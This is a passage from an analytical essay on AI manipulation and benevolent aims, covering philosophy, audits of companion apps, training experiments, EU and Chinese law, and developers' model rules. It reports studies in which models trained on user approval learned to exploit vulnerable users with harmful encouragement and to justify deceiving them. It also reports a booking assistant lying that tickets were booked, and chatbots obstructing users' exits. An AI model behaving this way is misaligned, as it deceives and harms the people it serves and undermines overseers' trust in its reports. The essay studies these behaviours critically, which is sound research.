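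Michael Klenk's definition, on which manipulators don't care whether they reveal reasons, also covers people who build a system with that indifference. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) adds a separate account of what it is to be manipulated. He proposes that behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. If Iago turned out to be a cyborg, he argues, whatever is wrong with Othello's beliefs would still be wrong with them, so Iago's capacities don't matter to whether Othello is manipulated. If a bad dream had given Othello the same false belief, his behaviour would be tragic but not manipulated. And if Desdemona really had been unfaithful, his belief would be true, but he could still complain about how he came to hold it.

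Under Klenk's account, the guide's user can complain without finding someone who intended to mislead her. However, his definition of being manipulated is moralised because it includes injustice, so she must show that she was entitled to something the guide didn't give her. Klenk says the injustice may be small, and he counts failing to take care to reveal reasons as an injustice where norms require that care. A company's good mission wouldn't cancel such an entitlement, although the user herself might waive it.

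### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Researchers who want to test an AI system for manipulation need something they can measure. Carroll and colleagues ask how a system might manipulate people without its designers intending it, and set aside cases in which people use AI to manipulate others. They describe four axes that a definition of manipulation could use: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

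A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. One can look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows lead from the system's decisions, through features of the world, to its reward. If a path runs through the user's state of mind, the system has an incentive to control that state. A simple diagram for the guide might be:

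reply → user feels guilty → user stays → reward

The same diagram describes the feed, because it leaves out the company's reasons for rewarding the system. Carroll and colleagues add that a system may fail to act on an incentive, for instance because it has too little data. They also expect more opportunities for manipulation when a system is rewarded in training for results over a long period, since no recommender can get someone addicted with a single video.

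Intent, in their sense, separates systems that reliably act on such incentives from those that influence people by chance. A system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this isn't a claim about machine minds and doesn't excuse designers. They also suggest a behavioural test, drawing on Kenton and colleagues' work on what makes a system an agent. The tester changes how the system's actions affect the world and watches whether the system adapts. If it adapts in a way that maintains or increases its influence on a person, the influence appears to be planned.

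One could run this test on the guide by assuring some users that the other participants don't mind when people leave, so that mentioning them no longer causes guilt. If the model switches mid-conversation to saying how disappointed the user's family will be, it is adapting to keep her there. If it keeps mentioning the participants to no effect, the tactic is only a habit left over from training. If it switches only after weeks of retraining, the goal of keeping her belongs to the training process and not to the trained system. The test therefore helps to tell the last two candidate aims apart.

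The test can't distinguish a benevolent system from a selfish one, because a good teacher also tries another explanation when the first one fails. Carroll and colleagues similarly object to researchers who would count all intentional influence as manipulative. A system that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. People might even ask a recommender to get them to learn more maths. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* likewise rejects requiring an AI system to have no stake in what people end up wanting, because a system can't explain something new and difficult without caring whether the listener understands, and what people believe affects what they want.

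Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if she assents to it and coerced if she doesn't. But an obvious guilt trip is neither persuasion nor coercion. Because of such cases, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), who adopt the axes of incentives, intent and covertness in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, treat covertness as a good proxy for manipulation rather than a necessary condition.

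*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a person towards an objective that is hidden from her. Applying this definition to the guide requires deciding which of the four aims is its objective. The company advertises its mission on the first screen, but it may never have told users that it trains the model on how many of them stay. If it hasn't, and the training objective is what counts, the guide's objective is hidden even though the company's mission is public.

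The last axis is harm. One definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss compares how a person fares with how she would have fared if the system had not acted. For a feed or a guide, somebody must choose which alternative to compare against, since the user might otherwise have gone to bed or opened a rival app. They must also judge which changes in her are bad, and using her changed preferences as the standard raises the same difficulty as before. Harm is the only one of the four axes directly connected to benevolence, and even harm depends on what happens to the user rather than what anyone hoped would happen.

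### Goodbyes on commercial apps

De Freitas and colleagues audited several commercial companion apps and one built for wellness. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the users, exchanging four pairs of messages with a chatbot before sending a stock goodbye, and two of the researchers classified the reply. They found manipulative farewells in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, but none on Flourish, the wellness app. They had predicted the Flourish result and take it as support for their assumption that an app's intended purpose influences its behaviour.

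That may be right, but Flourish differs from the others in more than its purpose. It is run as a public benefit corporation, which is legally committed to a public purpose as well as to profit. It was also the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras at the time, so the audit can't separate the effects of its mission from those of its revenue model. The other five apps all earn money from engagement, yet PolyBuzz's rate is more than four times Chai's, so a commercial aim doesn't determine an app's methods either.

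The audit also recorded only what the chatbots wrote, not what caused it. A designer may have instructed some of them to keep people talking, or training on engagement may have favoured clingy goodbyes. Carroll and colleagues mention that language models could also learn manipulative behaviour by imitating novels and other human writing. In the first case, the aim behind the behaviour would be the designer's, and in the second it would be the training objective, but in the third there need not be any aim behind it.

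The follow-up experiment is better evidence of what a system would learn if a company trained it on retention. The most effective farewell was a teaser, "before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who received it sent an average of 3.60 further messages, compared with 0.23 after an ordinary goodbye. That is about 16 times as many, although the paper's summary gives the figure as "up to 14×".

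Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative farewell, and in about three-quarters of them the person said again that they were leaving. If a system were trained to increase the number of messages after a goodbye, all of these conversations would count as successes. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app. A company that measured retention over months might therefore get a system that manipulates less, even if the company's aim was no better.

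### A model trained on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied training on ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They mainly trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, while other language models played the users and rated its replies. Over several rounds, the training made well-rated replies more likely. The models they trained were small and are now old, so the results don't describe current products.

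In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs or theft. When every user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them. The researchers then had only 2% of users reward encouragement, and the descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful habits, while it gave the other users appropriate advice.

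Nobody had instructed the model to exploit vulnerable people. It was trained to win users' approval, which sounds like a kind aim, and for 98% of users this produced roughly what a good therapist would say. A company that checked a few dozen conversations could easily have concluded that the system was serving the company's mission. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reveal the problem either.

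Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and quite often included a willingness to deceive users for their own good. Taken at face value, this reasoning describes paternalistic manipulation. But a language model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at its answers, and here it consistently supported whatever the training had rewarded, even when that meant misreading the user's situation. A system's stated benevolent aim is therefore poor evidence of what its behaviour is directed towards.

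Bad means were also hard to penalise in another setting, where a booking assistant learned to tell users, after running into an error, that it had booked their tickets. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying but began to steer people away from booking, for example by asking whether they were sure they wanted to visit New York in that weather. As with the three messages, a penalty affects only the misleading behaviour that someone detects.

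None of the users were real, and the researchers created the gullible ones for the experiment. The results therefore show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often training on real users' ratings does so.

### A recent model with a hidden goal

Google DeepMind has tested a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro from late 2025, on real people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Two groups discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. For one group, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. For the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A third group read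 cards with one-sided arguments instead.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one of eight tactics when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common. Another language model counted the tactics, and the researchers had checked its accuracy only on policy conversations, so they report no such figures for investments or supplements.

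The 8.8% figure shows that a model given a goal and forbidden to deceive can still use guilt and fear. It doesn't show that the goal caused the model to use them, because nobody talked to a version without a hidden goal. It also isn't evidence that the model developed an aim of its own, since the researchers told it which side to take.

Using more of these tactics didn't reliably change more minds. In the policy studies, both versions of the model influenced people more than the cards did, but the two versions didn't differ significantly. Participants were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when the model disparaged other groups or made participants doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct them for the number of comparisons. If they hold up, a guide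 trained on results might replace guilt trips with worse tactics, even if its company's mission is kind.

Akbulut and colleagues also describe recent tests that examine only what models write. DarkBench (2025) tests for patterns such as flattery and attempts to keep users from leaving, and PersuSafety (2025) tests whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks. These tests can identify a tactic regardless of its aim, but they can't show whether it would work on anyone. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed people's beliefs in the short term during everyday requests for advice. Here too, users didn't know the agents' incentives, so the result has little bearing on a guide whose users share its goal.

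A language model could respond to a benevolent aim in a way that a bandit algorithm can't, because a company can describe its mission to the model in words. DeepMind's design could test this with one more group, in which the model's goal is to help a participant keep a resolution she made herself and its other instructions are unchanged. If the model used guilt and fear much less often than in the other conversations, the aim would have affected which means it chose. The company would have to rule out guilt and fear explicitly if the model used them just as often.

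## How laws and AI developers' rules treat a good aim

A company that tells its model never to use guilt or fear must decide whether the rule still holds when those tactics would help the user. Lawmakers who ban manipulation face the same decision. They can define manipulation to exclude influence with a good aim, write an exception for good aims, or ignore aims.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

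Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation by AI systems. The European Commission published guidelines on the Act's bans in February 2025, which Pingen (2025), in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, describes as non-binding. Under the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the ban applies only if four conditions hold together:

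1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. This means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The result causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

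Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are so severe, the Commission thinks authorities should interpret the bans narrowly.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the wording of this ban. The amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds two bans to Article 5, one on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and one on those that generate child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados. Someone who uses such a system breaks the new bans only if she uses it for the purpose of generating the material. Her purpose matters only in the sense of what she is trying to produce, so good intentions make no difference.

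The Commission reads the word "purposefully" in the manipulation ban loosely, although the word seems to require an intention. On its reading, the ban covers techniques that are designed to undermine someone's autonomy or that "objectively aim" to do so. Such techniques typically exploit biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make a person easier to influence, plausibly including tiredness at midnight. The Commission adds, citing the Act's recitals (its explanatory preamble), that nobody need intend harm. The ban can apply even when a system has learned manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback without anyone wanting it to. A designer who never asked why his sentence worked therefore can't rely on his ignorance. He has a better defence if the manipulation was incidental and his company took suitable precautions against harm.

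The objective in the third condition can belong to the company that built the system, the company that uses it, or the system itself. The Commission distinguishes this objective from the product's "intended purpose", the use a company offers it for. The guide's intended purpose is to help people shop less, while the objective of its sentence is to stop them from leaving by making them feel guilty. In the terms used for the two physicians, the third condition concerns the plan for the means, not the motive.

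Neither app clearly meets the third condition by using one mildly guilt-inducing sentence. The Commission requires a substantial reduction in people's ability to decide, and normally judges this by the effect on an average member of the group the system targets. It also treats an informed decision as including knowledge of how an AI system may affect one's behaviour, which users of both apps lack. But most of them could still close the app. Suppose instead that both apps learn what makes each user feel guiltiest and use it every night, until many find it very hard to leave.

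| Condition | Feed, stronger version | Guide, stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| A company offers an AI system | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulative technique | Guilt tailored to each user's weak points | The same |
| Objective or effect of distorting behaviour | Users stay who would otherwise have left | The same |
| Significant harm is reasonably likely | Quite possibly, through lost sleep and compulsive viewing | Less likely, since users lose some sleep but gain control of their spending |

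### How harm separates the two apps

The apps differ only in the last row. The Commission counts physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and considers how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and whether it builds up over time. One of its examples is addictive design that leads to anxiety and then insomnia. Months of sleepless nights might therefore qualify, but ten minutes of unwanted videos wouldn't.

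Two of the Commission's examples involve chatbots whose makers want to improve people's health. In one, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get users to quit smoking. The Commission thinks the ban doesn't apply, because the long-term benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort of quitting and the chatbot makes no hidden attempt to influence people beyond promoting healthy habits. In the other, a company offers a well-being chatbot to support a healthy lifestyle, but the chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise without rest or water. If a heart attack or other serious harm is reasonably likely and the company hasn't taken suitable precautions, the ban applies, even though the company didn't intend any harm.

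The same is true of the invented apps. If the feed closed itself after twenty minutes, the ban probably wouldn't apply, however cynical its designer was. If the guide kept an exhausted lorry driver awake night after night, the ban might apply, because harm to other road users also counts. Under Noggle's original account or Klenk's, neither change would affect whether the apps manipulate people, because the designers' intentions and reasons for choosing the message would stay the same.

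A benevolent company is more likely to guard against such dangers, but a selfish company that took the same precautions to avoid a fine would get the same credit.

Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a legal blog article, describes the guidelines as requiring an intention to cause significant harm, and suggests that manipulation for the user's benefit may therefore be lawful. But the guidelines treat intention as unnecessary in several places. The article's conclusion is often still right, because much well-meant manipulation isn't likely to do significant harm. It is wrong about the well-being chatbot, which the ban covers even though its maker intended no harm.

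A second ban, in Article 5(1)(b), might affect the guide more than the feed. It covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, even if they don't impair an informed decision. The Commission thinks being over-indebted can count as such a situation, but loneliness doesn't. Many people who seek help with compulsive shopping will be in debt, as Ines is. The ban still requires significant harm, so it wouldn't stop a guide that helped her. But whatever its mission, a guide that exploited her debts and made things worse could break the ban.

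A message that falls outside both bans can still be unlawful. EU consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices, whether or not they cause significant harm. The Digital Services Act bars online platforms from using dark patterns, which are interface designs that mislead people or push them into choices they don't intend.

### Persuasion, consent and medical treatment

The Commission contrasts manipulation with "lawful persuasion", which the ban doesn't cover. It says manipulation "often aims at benefitting the manipulator" at the other person's expense, while persuasion aligns both parties' interests. The word "often" makes a selfish aim a sign of manipulation rather than a requirement. To count as persuasion, an AI system's influence must also include accurate information and an explanation of the system's objectives and how it works. The guide shares its user's goal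 but hasn't explained the guilt.

In another of the Commission's examples, an app uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a language faster. The Commission says this app isn't manipulative if it is open about the techniques and users freely agree to them. By contrast, the Commission lists the smoking chatbot under the heading of manipulative, deceptive and exploitative systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm. The examples suggest that a user's informed consent can stop an influence from being manipulation, while a benevolent aim only makes the ban less likely to apply. The Commission doesn't state this as a principle, though, and may not have chosen its words with the distinction in mind.

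Recital 29 also protects lawful practices in medical treatment. The Commission explains that a therapist may use subliminal AI techniques to treat a mental illness if she follows the law and medical standards, including getting explicit consent from the patient or a legal representative. This is the closest the Act comes to an exception for good aims, but a good aim alone isn't enough to qualify. A hospital chatbot that, like Barnhill's nurse, flirted with a stubborn patient to get him to take his heart drug couldn't rely on the exception without his consent. The ban probably wouldn't apply anyway, because the drug helps him.

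### China's rules on human-like services

China adopted more specific rules in April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. They cover AI services that imitate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction, such as companion apps. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), Article 8 forbids providers from using emotional manipulation to induce unreasonable decisions that harm users' legitimate rights and interests. It also forbids them from inducing emotional dependency by catering to users excessively.

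Like the European ban, the rule on emotional manipulation depends partly on harm, although the summary mentions no requirement that the harm be significant. A user who stays to finish an exercise she signed up for has hardly made an unreasonable decision, so the guide would probably comply. Other provisions are stricter about methods. Providers must not design services to control users' psychology. When a user asks to leave, providers must end the service promptly and not obstruct her exit by continuing the interaction. If the guide showed its sentence after she had asked to leave, it could break this rule however much the exercise would help her. The farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded on companion apps are a clearer example of such obstruction.

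The rules probably wouldn't apply to the feed, since a video feed doesn't imitate a person. They might cover the guide if it talked like a sympathetic friend, unless it counted as a learning service, which the rules exclude. So the guide is more likely to face restrictions than the feed, even though its aim is kinder.

The rules don't treat emotional influence as bad in itself, since they require providers to produce calming content for users who show extreme emotions and encourage them to seek help. The fines are small by European standards, at most 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000) where a violation endangers life or health and has harmful consequences.

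### Sunstein's right against manipulation

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar best known for his work on nudges, defines manipulation in a 2025 book as a kind of trickery that doesn't respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. The definition doesn't depend on whom the trick is meant to benefit, so it includes paternalistic manipulation. Dr Rasmussin means well, but he is still tricking his patient by giving selective survival figures. The guide is harder to classify because its sentence is true and it hides little from the user except the reason for including it.

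Sunstein thinks people have a moral right not to be manipulated, whether by companies or by well-meaning officials. He is more cautious about a legal right, because a general ban on manipulation could be both vague and too broad. His *Manipulation as Theft* proposes starting with bans on particular practices, especially those by which companies in effect steal from people. Hidden fees are an obvious candidate. Such a law would be unlikely to cover the guide, which takes none of its user's money and takes up her time only in service of her own goal. The guide's good aim therefore makes legal action against it less likely, but doesn't stop its influence from being manipulation if it otherwise qualifies.

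### What AI developers tell their models

AI developers also write rules for how their models may influence people. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude forbids manipulation. Claude must not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency, and it may appeal to emotions or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. These rules restrict methods, whatever the purpose. If the guide ran on Claude, it might be allowed to make users regret dropping their own plan, but not to make them feel guilty about strangers, even for their own good. This is close to Noggle's distinction between fitting and unfitting emotions.

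The constitution also protects users from the companies that build products on Claude, but in narrower terms. Those companies can't have Claude manipulate users against their interests, for instance through false urgency or threats. A guide company might argue that guilt isn't against its users' interests, but the general rule would still apply to what Claude writes, so the argument would do little to help the company.

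By contrast, the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, forbid a model to ever steer a user in pursuit of an agenda "of its own", and they list psychological manipulation as one way of steering. A model that uses a little guilt to keep Ines to a plan she made herself is arguably pursuing her agenda, so the rule doesn't clearly forbid it. With Gloria, who never asked to shop less, the same guilt would serve someone else's agenda. Whether the rule applies therefore depends more on whose goal the model is pursuing than on whether that goal is good for the user.

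Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is meant to identify dangerous capabilities before they cause severe harm. The September 2025 version added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. The framework calls for stronger safeguards on models that reach the threshold, but it doesn't forbid any particular method of influence. A guide that nags people about their shopping falls far below the threshold.

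### The disclosure test

Anthropic's constitution adds a test that a person could also use. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Dr Rasmussin does badly on this test despite his kindness, since he could hardly tell his patient, "I mentioned only the people who die so that you would refuse." The test is attractive to rule-makers because they can apply it without a theory of which emotions are fitting, and because it identifies hidden influence just as easily when the aim is good.

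The test is less good at catching influence that nobody hides. Janice's father would pass if he said, "I'm trying to make you feel guilty about Brazil, and I'm not ashamed of it," even though the guilt would still be excessive and still make her cancel her holiday. The result also depends on what embarrasses the influencer. A designer who is convinced he is helping people may be comfortable explaining that he uses guilt, while a more scrupulous colleague would be embarrassed to. A benevolent aim can therefore make the test easier to pass without changing what happens to the user.

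This matters less than it might within the constitution, because failing the test is only a warning sign and passing it doesn't show that the influence is acceptable. The separate rule that emotional appeals must be accurate and relevant would still exclude the father's tactic. European law also has a partial safeguard. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban extends to cases in which a person knows about a technique but can't resist its effect. That might cover a severe and relentless guilt trip, but probably not a mild one.

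Companies could improve on the test by actually making the disclosure and letting users turn such messages off, because users' choices would be better evidence than the designer's comfort.

### Why a rule-maker might ignore aims

Even someone who thinks that manipulation depends on the influencer's aim could reasonably leave aims out of a law. Aims are hard to prove. The Commission notes that a manipulative objective is often neither transparent nor stated in the information a company provides, such as instructions and sales materials. Good aims are also easy to claim, so if they were a defence, the feed's company could say that it aimed to relieve loneliness.

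The argument from proof has limits, because criminal courts regularly infer intentions from conduct, and a company's test records may show exactly why it kept a sentence. Effects can also be hard to prove, and the Commission concedes that psychological harm is difficult to measure. The argument is stronger against considering motives than against considering plans, because an investigator may well find a memo explaining that guilt keeps users from leaving, but cannot easily check whether the company cares about them.

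Under the AI Act, a memo showing that a company aimed to distort users' behaviour would help an authority establish the third condition, but a memo expressing concern for users wouldn't refute evidence that the system distorted their behaviour. This is harsh on sincere companies, but it gives them a reason to find out what their systems do.

The main objection to ignoring aims is that this could outlaw useful treatments. A ban on every technique that bypasses reasoning would stop Ines from using the conditioning exercise she asked for, and a smoker from using subliminal therapy. It could also stop companies from sending their employees fake phishing emails to teach them about fraud. The phishing exercise is hard to justify by consent alone, because it is less useful if employees know when to expect it. The Commission places it outside the ban on the grounds that the deception is temporary,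 serves training and causes no significant harm.

A rule-maker can allow most such tools without examining anyone's motives. The law can require informed consent, professional standards or evidence that a treatment works, and it can exempt techniques that are unlikely to do serious harm. Ines could then have her exercise, but a bank would need Gloria's consent before using it on her. These conditions would sometimes keep help from someone who needs it but refuses it, such as an addict who denies having a problem. A doctor who knows him well might be justified in manipulating him, but an exception broad enough for that doctor would also cover a company that had classed millions of strangers as addicts based on their spending.
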